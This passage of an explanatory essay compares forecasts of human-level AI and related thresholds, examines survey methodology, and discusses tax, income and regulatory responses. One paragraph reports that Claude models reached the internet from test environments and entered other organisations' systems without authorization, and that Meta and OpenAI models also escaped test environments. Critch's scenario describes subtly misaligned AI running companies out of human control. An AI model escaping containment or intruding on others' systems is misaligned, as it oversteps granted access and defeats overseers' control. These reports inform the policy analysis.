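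A technology company's successful entry into one industry would be easier to check than its ability to enter and lead any industry, and would come sooner. Forecasters could ask when a technology company will first become one of the three largest sellers in an established physical industry within three years of entering it, without buying a major producer. A company entering the car industry would have to be selling several million cars a year by then, whereas Xiaomi took three years to deliver its first.

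## When each threshold is expected

Forecasters have put dates on most of these thresholds, but the forecasts come from very different groups, and some are years old. AI Impacts didn't publish the December 2024 answers about HLMI and FAOL until September 2026. The dates for that round come from Portfolio's report.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during that year. Its staff publish their own forecast dates. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also gives results from a contest, held with the website AI Digest, in which 413 people forecast AI progress in 2025.

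| Threshold | Forecasters | When asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL | Published AI researchers | 2016 | 50% by 2061 and 2136 |
| HLMI and FAOL | Published AI researchers | 2022 | 50% by 2060 and 2164 |
| HLMI and FAOL | Published AI researchers | October 2023 | 50% by 2047 and 2116 |
| HLMI and FAOL | Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 and 2098 |
| LEAP's AGI | LEAP's experts | Spring 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
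| LEAP's AGI | LEAP's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts | Spring 2026 | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| HLMI for cognitive tasks only | Participants in the AI Digest contest | For the 2025 contest | 2030 |
| AGI, as Cybernews defined it | 103 researchers | October 2026 | 2029–2031 |
| AI researchers that a company would prefer to human ones | AI Futures Project staff | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
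| AI able to automate all white-collar work | AI Futures Project staff | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Tech company singularity | Critch | July 2021 | 2030–2035 |
| Tech company singularity | Critch | April 2022 | 2027–2033 |

The Cybernews date is the median answer. According to Playtech, 22.3% of researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it within three to five. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much lower threshold than HLMI.

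Critch's dates are his own judgement and don't come from a survey or prediction market. When he gave the later of his two forecasts, published researchers expected HLMI around 2060, about three decades after his date for the tech company singularity. This gap probably reflects Critch's disagreement with the researchers more than a difference in difficulty between the two thresholds. He saw only "some chance" that the tech company singularity would come before AGI, so he presumably expected AGI early as well.

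### How three answers become a date

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives three answers about a milestone such as HLMI. Half of them estimate how many years it will take until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half estimate how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gives a probability for every year, and then average the probabilities across respondents for each year. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

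The date at which the average forecast reaches 50% can differ from almost every researcher's own forecast. Suppose one researcher is certain that machines will be able to do every job by 2060, and another is certain that this will take until 2300. For the 240 years in between, the average of their probabilities is 50%, although one gives 100% and the other gives 0%.

Adamczewski found a similar split in the 2023 answers about FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another near 100%. When opinion is this divided, a few people changing their answers can move the date by decades, which may be why the date for FAOL went from 2136 to 2164, then to 2116 and 2098. The answers about HLMI were less polarised, so its date is a better guide to what a typical respondent thinks.

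Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse, because a few enormous answers would distort the mean. In 2023, the mean answer for when FAOL would be 90% likely was about a million years, while the median was 100 years.

The fitted curves are a minor problem. Grace and colleagues fit gamma distributions, which can match two of a respondent's answers exactly but not always three. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three answers, and the overall results hardly changed. Combining the responses by median instead of mean, and pooling the answers about tasks with those about occupations, made a much larger difference.

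| Adamczewski's analyses of the 2023 answers | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled median reaches 80% sooner than HLMI does on its own, even though the pool includes the much later answers about FAOL. This is because people who expect to wait several centuries keep the mean low for a very long time but have little effect on the median. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice.

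He is much more confident that a summary should show how widely the experts disagree. The middle half of them would give automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%. He also advises against reporting a single year. The researchers whose average forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 also gave it a 10% chance by 2027, so they did not think it was safely decades away.

### How much the wording matters

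AI Impacts assigns the two questions at random, so the people asked about HLMI and those asked about FAOL should have similar views. Yet in 2016 the forecast date for FAOL was 75 years later than the one for HLMI. The gap was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. It is just as clear in the median answers from 2023, so it isn't caused by averaging.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
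| Years until it is 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until it is 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until it is 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the wording alone must cause it. Respondents may instead see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the survey's designers do.

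The questionnaire also told only the people asked about HLMI to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This probably explains little of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. If respondents saw a 30% chance that a war or a ban would stop AI research altogether, a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years would fall to 21%, still far above the median answer of 2% for FAOL.

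The preceding questions are a more likely cause. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have left them thinking of hard cases. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about FAOL without the earlier questions.

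A third estimate is closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL forecast. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and the 93 they gave for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because one area of AI is much less than all human work and the calculation leaves out any acceleration.

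Forecasts also depend a good deal on whether respondents are given fixed years or fixed probabilities. In 2023, those given fixed probabilities put HLMI in 2040, and those given fixed years put it in 2057. The fixed-years format has produced later dates in every round for which Grace and colleagues compare the two. One possible reason is that asking when HLMI will be 50% likely implies that it will be at some point, whereas someone asked for its chance within ten years can answer zero.

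Two ways of asking the same people about the same event gave dates 17 years apart, a gap almost as large as the shift in the HLMI date between 2016 and 2024. We can't tell which format gets closer to what respondents believe, and combining them only gives a date in between. But AI Impacts combines them in every round, so the change between rounds is more reliable than any single date.

### How much the respondents matter

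For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of a survey with such a low response rate, since researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened it and would probably have answered differently.

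AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. It also cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which suggests a response rate of around 10% for surveys sent to over 20,000 people. A normal response rate doesn't rule out bias, but the known biases here make the date for HLMI too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI sooner than others, and they were 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

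Including more company researchers would probably make the date earlier. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. An earlier date wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. Company researchers see systems that outsiders don't, but people who expect advanced AI soon also have more reason to join such a company.

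The best evidence that forecasts depend on who is asked comes from comparing LEAP with the AI Digest contest. LEAP's date is about 20 years later than the contest's. The contest asked about AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, while LEAP's definition of AGI is less strict about the share of tasks and the cost. That difference should make LEAP's date earlier, apart from any delay before such systems go on sale. People who enter a contest about AI progress follow the subject closely and may well expect more progress than LEAP's experts do.

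The real difference is probably even larger, because LEAP's dates apply only if AGI comes before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only

0.8 × 50% = 40%,

and the year in which it reaches 50% is later than 2050. The calculation is rough, since the expert with the median probability needn't be the one with the median date.

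LEAP's experts don't agree among themselves either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in their forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. It also found that nearly all the forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders have warned of. Portfolio reports that the public predicted slower progress than the experts on 71% of LEAP's questions.

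The Anthropic survey by Sacher and colleagues found a similar gap between the company's staff and US workers in their answers about their own jobs. People closer to AI development tend to give earlier dates, whichever definition they are given.

### Dates for growth and employment

Most researchers expect a delay between HLMI and faster economic growth, so their dates for HLMI are not growth forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely a dramatic increase in the pace of global technological progress would be after HLMI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. If HLMI came in 2042, the median answer would imply an 80% chance of such an increase by 2072. Growth of 30% a year could come later still, because faster technological progress need not raise growth that much.

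Grace and colleagues also asked the same respondents about an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress over ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. That fits poorly with a 20% chance of a dramatic increase within two years, unless the respondents expected most of the acceleration to come in the last three of the five years, or expected HLMI to exist for some time before it took over research.

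The delay between feasibility and adoption matters most for employment, but few forecasters give separate dates for the two. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is an exception. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It then gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI, and a 50% chance that it will be within ten.

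Adding the two medians gives about 2044 as the year when AI does half of all knowledge work. This is the opinion of one commentator, who reasons that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

According to Portfolio, LEAP's experts also expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. Assisting with an hour of work is much less than replacing the worker, so both figures are compatible with almost any date for HLMI.

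### How much the date of asking matters

If the same people forecast the same milestone twice and give different dates, the change cannot be due to a different definition or different respondents. The AI Futures Project is the clearest example, because its staff update their forecasts every few months.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the staff, then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. A company has reached that milestone when it would rather rely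 on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

The main reason was a METR report of 5 November on AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI does not speed up progress that much until five months later.

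This evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it said could help competitors. The estimate also measures progress by scores on well-specified tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests exaggerate what AI can do in real research, where tasks are messier. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks AI completes with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's tests would predict.

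Naam's objection is strong against forecasts that extrapolate from test scores, but weaker against the claim that AI is already speeding up research. A company with enough people to divide up the work can save a great deal of time with systems that finish only short tasks reliably. But Naam's data suggest that doing without those people will take longer than the tests imply. Thezvi, who thinks the update is in the right direction, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

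Even if the milestone does arrive in 2027, it would fall short of HLMI because its definition covers a single occupation, requires no physical work, and compares an all-AI team with an all-human team. An AI team that ran experiments a hundred times faster than people could win that comparison while still being worse at choosing which experiments to run. AI able to automate all white-collar work would be closer to cognitive HLMI, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. That milestone doesn't cover physical work either.

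Published researchers changed their minds almost as abruptly a few years earlier. Their date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. In 2023, AI Impacts also invited researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two, but the new respondents had similar opinions to the others, so the larger sample doesn't explain the change.

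Their forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. HLMI requires machines to do all of these tasks and every other one. If respondents based their HLMI date on the hardest tasks they could think of, it should not have moved by 13 years unless the dates for those tasks did too. More likely, many of them gave a general impression of how fast AI was advancing, and that impression changed in 2023.

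### How earlier forecasts have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast of HLMI for 2042, but the same people have made shorter-term forecasts that can now be checked. In the AI Digest contest, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The AI Futures Project notes that, taken naively, accurate forecasts of test scores suggest that cognitive HLMI is on course for 2030, the participants' median forecast.

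However, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups may have agreed about 2025 and disagreed only about later years. A good record over one year therefore gives little reason to prefer a forecast of 2030 to one of 2045.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. The scenario's takeoff runs from January to December 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would come about 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would come after about 28 to 43 months, between roughly August 2027 and November 2028.

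By mid-2026, the scenario had overestimated the speed of AI progress, but by November its authors thought AI was speeding up research earlier than they had predicted. These assessments are compatible because test scores and revenue show how far AI has come, while the METR estimate concerns how fast it is now progressing. If the estimate is right, the lag from 2025 could disappear within a year or so.

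Many well-informed people expected much less from 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Kokotajlo had expected trends in test scores to slow down, if anything, and had put the chance of an acceleration like the one that followed at about 4%.

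In 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had already solved one of these seven famous problems without AI. In November 2026, AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof doesn't make the forecast wrong, but 60% spread evenly over 15 years is only 4% a year. Unless the experts put most of that chance in the first year or two, the proof came sooner than they expected.

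Researchers in 2016 were evidently too optimistic about many particular kinds of work, even though later researchers expect HLMI sooner than they did. AI Impacts asked about 18 of its tasks both in 2016 and in later rounds, and respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of them. They also gave later dates for the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople.

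This makes the oldest forecasts in the table nearly useless. A reader in late 2026 has no reason to prefer 2061 to 2042, since AI Impacts has asked a similar group almost the same question three times since 2016 and got an earlier date each time. Forecasters who took all the available evidence into account would sometimes have to move their date later. Three moves in the same direction aren't many, but they suggest respondents adjust too slowly.

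Respondents gave the 2042 date two years ago, before any of the results from 2025 and 2026. Between the last two rounds, the date moved five years earlier in 14 months. If it had kept moving at that pace, a survey in December 2026 would put HLMI at about 2033. That extrapolates from a single interval, and the date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. The date could also stay later if robot prices fall slowly. But AI has become much better at computer work since 2024, and a new survey would very probably give a date earlier than 2042.

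## What each definition asks of governments and companies

HLMI would mainly affect people who live on wages, so a government that expects it has to plan how they will get an income. A tech company singularity could give one company extraordinary power whether or not anyone lost a job, so preparing for it means deciding what such a company may do. If output or AI profits rise sharply, the main question is who gets the money. The right time to act also varies, because some measures work only before the threshold and others do harm if a government adopts them too soon.

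### Taxes when wages shrink

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages. If wages make up half of national income, a 30% tax on them brings in 15% of national income. If machines cut wages to a tenth of national income, the same tax brings in 3%, just as more people need support. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose changing the tax system in two stages.

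In the first stage, people's work loses most of its value, but people still buy most of what the economy produces. The government would then tax mainly consumption and pay everyone an equal share of the proceeds. Under a 25% consumption tax, $100 of wages buys $80 worth of goods, so the tax affects a worker like a 20% tax on wages. But it also reduces what $100 of existing savings will buy, so it reaches someone who owns AI shares and has no job. Because the rate stays the same from year to year, people gain nothing by spending their money sooner instead of investing it.

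In the second stage, AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they can use, reinvest nearly everything. That leaves too little consumption to tax, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI capital itself. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If $100 trillion of AI capital grows to $120 trillion in a year, a 4% tax gives people $4.8 trillion, and the capital still grows by about 15% a year. If people care less about extra income later, when they will be rich anyway, the best rate is about 11%. That tax raises $13.2 trillion in the first year but slows growth to about 7%, so after about 14 years it raises less each year than the 4% tax would.

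Proposals to tax "compute" can mean taxing chips and data centers or taxing the services they provide. Korinek and Lockwood would start with services sold to consumers, such as a chatbot subscription or robot cleaning, and leave taxes on chips and robots mainly to the second stage. Until then, taxing the equipment would discourage investment that makes goods cheaper. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* draws the same distinction in arguing against compute taxes. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* adds that the case for them rests on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. Leaving chips untaxed suits AI companies, and Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. But their argument follows from a standard result in tax theory, published in 1971 and unrelated to AI.

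A tax on machines could postpone HLMI without changing what machines can do. If a machine does a job for $18 an hour and a worker charges $20, a 20% tax raises the machine's cost to $21.60. The machine then fails HLMI's requirement that it be cheaper than a worker, and the employer pays $20 for work that would otherwise have cost $18.

In work that Korinek and Lockwood describe, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that taxing labor-replacing machines can encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. This is one good reason to introduce such taxes before HLMI arrives, because they have this effect only while people's labor is still worth something.

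### Basic income, paid work and ownership

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, commented on a draft of the tax plan in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025). He agrees that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes but finds the change less dramatic, because wages can shrink as a share of income without falling in dollars. In the example above, 3% of an economy five times as large is as much money as 15% of the old one. Many countries also already tax consumption and profits. Korinek and Lockwood accept much of this in their final version, but they point out that corporate taxes now largely exempt the ordinary return on investment, which their second-stage tax would have to reach.

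Weinzierl worries more about what people will do without jobs. He doubts that a large basic income would keep a society healthy and suggests subsidising work instead, including work that people find meaningful but nobody pays for today. Suppose a machine can do a job for $4 an hour, so an employer will pay a person no more than that. Raising the person's pay to $20 would take a subsidy of $16 an hour. Over a year of 1,800 hours, the subsidy would come to $28,800 for work worth $7,200, which is in effect a basic income with a work requirement.

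Paying people on the condition that they work makes sense only if work benefits them in ways they overlook when deciding whether to take a job, as Korinek and Lockwood note, citing Korinek's earlier work with Megan Juelfs. It might, since people often underestimate how much they will miss their colleagues and a daily routine. But a choir or a sports club can also provide company and routine without a subsidised employer, which weakens the case for paying people specifically to work.

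Retraining helps only while there are jobs to retrain for. A course that costs $30,000 in fees and lost pay, and raises earnings by $10,000 a year, takes three years of work to pay for itself. If AI masters office work long before physical work, as LEAP's definition of AGI allows, an insurance clerk who becomes an electrician could easily earn that back, but would be much less likely to do so by retraining for another office job. After HLMI, the only jobs left would be those where being human is an advantage and those that people will do for less than a machine costs.

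Governments can give people a stake in AI as an alternative to taxing its owners. A government can buy AI shares through a public investment fund or give shares directly to citizens, an idea called Universal Basic Capital. Korinek and Lockwood see such holdings as insurance, because they bring modest returns if AI stalls and large ones if it transforms the economy, without anyone having to predict which will happen.

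The difficulty is that the fund would have to be very large. Paying $12,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, which would require a fund of about $102 trillion earning a 4% return. Even if its AI shares grew 20-fold in value, the government would have to invest about $5 trillion at the start. If it invested $500 billion instead, the same growth would let the fund pay each person about $1,200 a year, which is useful but not enough to live on. A government that owns shares in AI companies would also lose money whenever it regulated them strictly.

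### Acting on a feasibility test

A feasibility test gives earlier warning than employment figures because machines can do a job before employers replace anyone. But it isn't a good trigger for taxes or benefits. When machines can first do every job, most people might still be employed, and a heavy tax on machines would only delay cheaper goods. HLMI can also come too late, because a single task like the perfumer's could hold it back until long after most wages had disappeared.

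New taxes also take time to introduce. Australia moved fairly quickly, announcing its goods and services tax in August 1998 and beginning to collect it in July 2000. The United States has no national tax of this kind, and Congress would have to agree on one before officials could start building the system to collect it.

A government can pass a law early that ties tax rates to published statistics, so that it doesn't have to wait for anyone to declare HLMI. For example, the law could raise the consumption tax and lower the tax on wages by one percentage point whenever the labor share falls by two percentage points. Using a three-year average would keep a single data center boom from triggering the change. The adjustment would still be reasonable if the labor share fell for reasons unrelated to AI, because revenue from taxing wages would shrink in that case too.

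### Useful services instead of autonomous agents

Critch thought the main task was to influence what technology companies build. In his 2022 post, he proposed that scientists, regulators, investors and the public shame companies out of building autonomous agents, and he suggested how to persuade each group. Scientists might be swayed by the argument that a system trained to fight for its survival is useless to the people overseeing it, and by a comparison with nuclear weapons, which he called the uncontrolled versions of nuclear reactors. He would tell regulators that uncontrollable systems are useful mainly for terrorism, and investors that such systems put off both regulators and the scientists a company wants to hire. He thought much of the public already feared AI it can't control, and that nobody should mock people for this.

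The products he wanted instead are what Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls comprehensive AI services. Each service does a limited task that people have set. A translation system, for instance, could translate far better than any human without having any aims beyond the text. One service would develop new ones, so together they could eventually do everything a general agent could, and people would have less reason to build the agent. Drexler acknowledges that people could also use the services to build dangerous agents. He considers agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, a particularly difficult problem.

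Agents have since become some of the companies' most important products. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic began selling agents that operate computers and write software, and customers now leave them to work for hours. Critch expected usefulness to be an argument against agents, but companies sell these because they are useful. The models in Andon Labs' vending simulation are given the task of making as much money as they can in a year, which is the kind of goal that worried Drexler.

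None of this amounts to autonomous AGI in Critch's sense, because people still choose the goals. They have less secure control over how agents pursue those goals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments.

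Drexler also expected broad abilities to come from combining many specialised systems. Instead, a single model such as Claude Fable 5.2 writes software, does office work and controls robots. A company can still sell it as a set of limited services, but the limits depend on which accounts, tools and funds the model can use rather than on its abilities. Critics would therefore do better to press companies about those permissions, and about how long a model may run without a person checking it, than to object to agents in general.

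It is unclear whether such pressure works. The commenter who thought technology companies are much better at steering the public than the public is at steering them recommended explaining the risks honestly to decision-makers, preferably through people who already work in international policy. Events since then mostly support this advice. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. If public shame were a strong force, it should have discouraged this.

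Governments have had more effect. ARI (2026) reports that three US states have passed laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced AI, and that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of new models, using criteria it has not specified. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, so the companies are trying to influence regulation too.

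### Automated companies that nobody directs

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch also describes a danger that could arise without any company becoming fully general. No single person, company or AI system causes the disaster, which begins when companies buy software that recommends better business decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

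Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another, until they no longer need anything from companies run by people. The automated companies still have boards, but the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only keeping it content. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so nobody can show a court that customers have suffered. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

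Critch tells the story in several versions to show that the details hardly matter. Software may replace engineers before managers, or banks may automate fast enough to keep track of the payments. If one country regulates strictly, production moves to countries that don't, and the strict country must relax its rules or lose influence. Because competition drives the process in every version, fixing or closing one company would not stop it. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate more.

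One weakness of the story is that if each company's AI reliably did what the owners wanted, they could tell it to stop using up the drinking water. Critch answers that the companies' real objectives lie in large networks of parameters that have been trained for productive business and that nobody fully understands. The extinction scenario therefore requires both subtly misaligned AI and boards and governments that notice too late. A milder version requires much less, since every owner might prefer clean water but expect competitors to keep polluting. Governments have often solved this ordinary problem with taxes and bans, but they can do so only while they can still tell what the companies are doing.

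A government watching for a tech company singularity could miss all this, because each company might stay in its own industry. The government would have to track how many decisions companies leave to AI and how much automated companies trade with one another, as well as how widely any one of them could expand.

### Rules for companies and rules for models

Most early proposals for regulating advanced AI covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing also cost at least $100 million. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should cover large developers instead.

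Their practical reason is that training compute has become a poor measure of ability, because a small model can match a larger one if it has more time to work on each question. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading ones at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Their more basic reason is that compute is hard to define. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, on data that another model used 2 × 10^25 operations to write, the total passes the threshold only if the operations used to write the data are counted.

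More fundamentally, some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from a model. A developer may let a spy steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety tests. It may also use its systems to trade on financial markets without releasing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if the institution is badly run. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general AI research, and could require regular disclosures about dangerous abilities. Nobody would then have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

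A developer might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and the attempt would be obvious because there are so few developers at the frontier. A harder problem is that models well behind the frontier might one day help people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, though they favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

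California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, combines both approaches. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

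The choice of trigger matters most for a developer that does not release its best system. An example would be a lab that spends $2 billion of its investors' money a year, sells nothing, and trains an exceptionally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations.

| Rule | What triggers it | Status | Would it cover this lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations, costing at least $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 | No |
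| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Law | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | Over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Proposal | Yes |
| White House Accord | The company's signature | Voluntary | Only if it signs |

A lab could develop HLMI before it had any customers. A revenue threshold protects small businesses from paperwork, but research spending is a much better sign of which developers are near the frontier.

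President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It applies to six named companies, each of which promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

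CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January date. A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no fine.

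Auditors could still help a good deal, since developers have so far done most of their own safety testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. If one auditor tests whether a model can break into a bank and another only reads the company's policies, both companies would meet the commitment, and the public would learn little by comparing the results. The accord also covers model safety but not market power, so a company could keep every promise in it while becoming able to take over any industry.

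### A company that could enter any market

Competition law places few limits on an ability that a company hasn't used. Being able to enter a market is legal and usually good for customers, because established companies keep their prices lower if they fear a new competitor. Under US law, an illegal monopoly generally requires both power over a particular market and conduct that shuts out competitors. A fully general company might have that power in AI services but not in shipping or banking.

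Takeovers are easier for regulators to challenge, and they are also the quickest way for a company to lead a new industry. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission tried to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app, partly because Meta might otherwise have entered the market with its own app. Early the next year, a federal judge refused to block the purchase. Meta clearly had the money and the engineers to build an app, but the commission had not shown that it would probably have done so. A fully general company would clearly be able to enter the market, so the case would depend on whether it had wanted to. The European Union already requires the largest platform companies to report planned purchases of digital businesses. A similar rule for AI developers would have to cover all industries, because a fully general company could also buy businesses outside the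 digital sector, such as shipping lines.

If a company enters 20 industries and cuts prices by 10% in each, customers benefit, and regulators have little reason to object under a law concerned mainly with prices. They may have more reason once the company stops selling its best AI to the businesses it now competes with. US courts rarely force a company to supply its rivals, but a legislature could require access on equal terms, as many have for telephone networks. Equal access would make a tech company singularity less likely, because established firms could use the same machines. It would also spread potentially dangerous systems and strengthen the competitive pressure behind Critch's multipolar failure. A rule against withholding AI therefore needs an exception for safety, which companies would try to exploit.

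Governments can also tax monopoly profits. Korinek and Lockwood note that, in theory, a tax on returns above the minimum investors would have required doesn't discourage investment. But those returns are hard to identify in practice. Suppose ten developers invest $50 billion each, nine fail, and the tenth is worth $600 billion. The tenth seems to have made an excess of $550 billion, but investors as a group put in $500 billion to get $600 billion. If they had expected a tax to take most of the $550 billion, few would have invested.

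### Sharing the money afterwards

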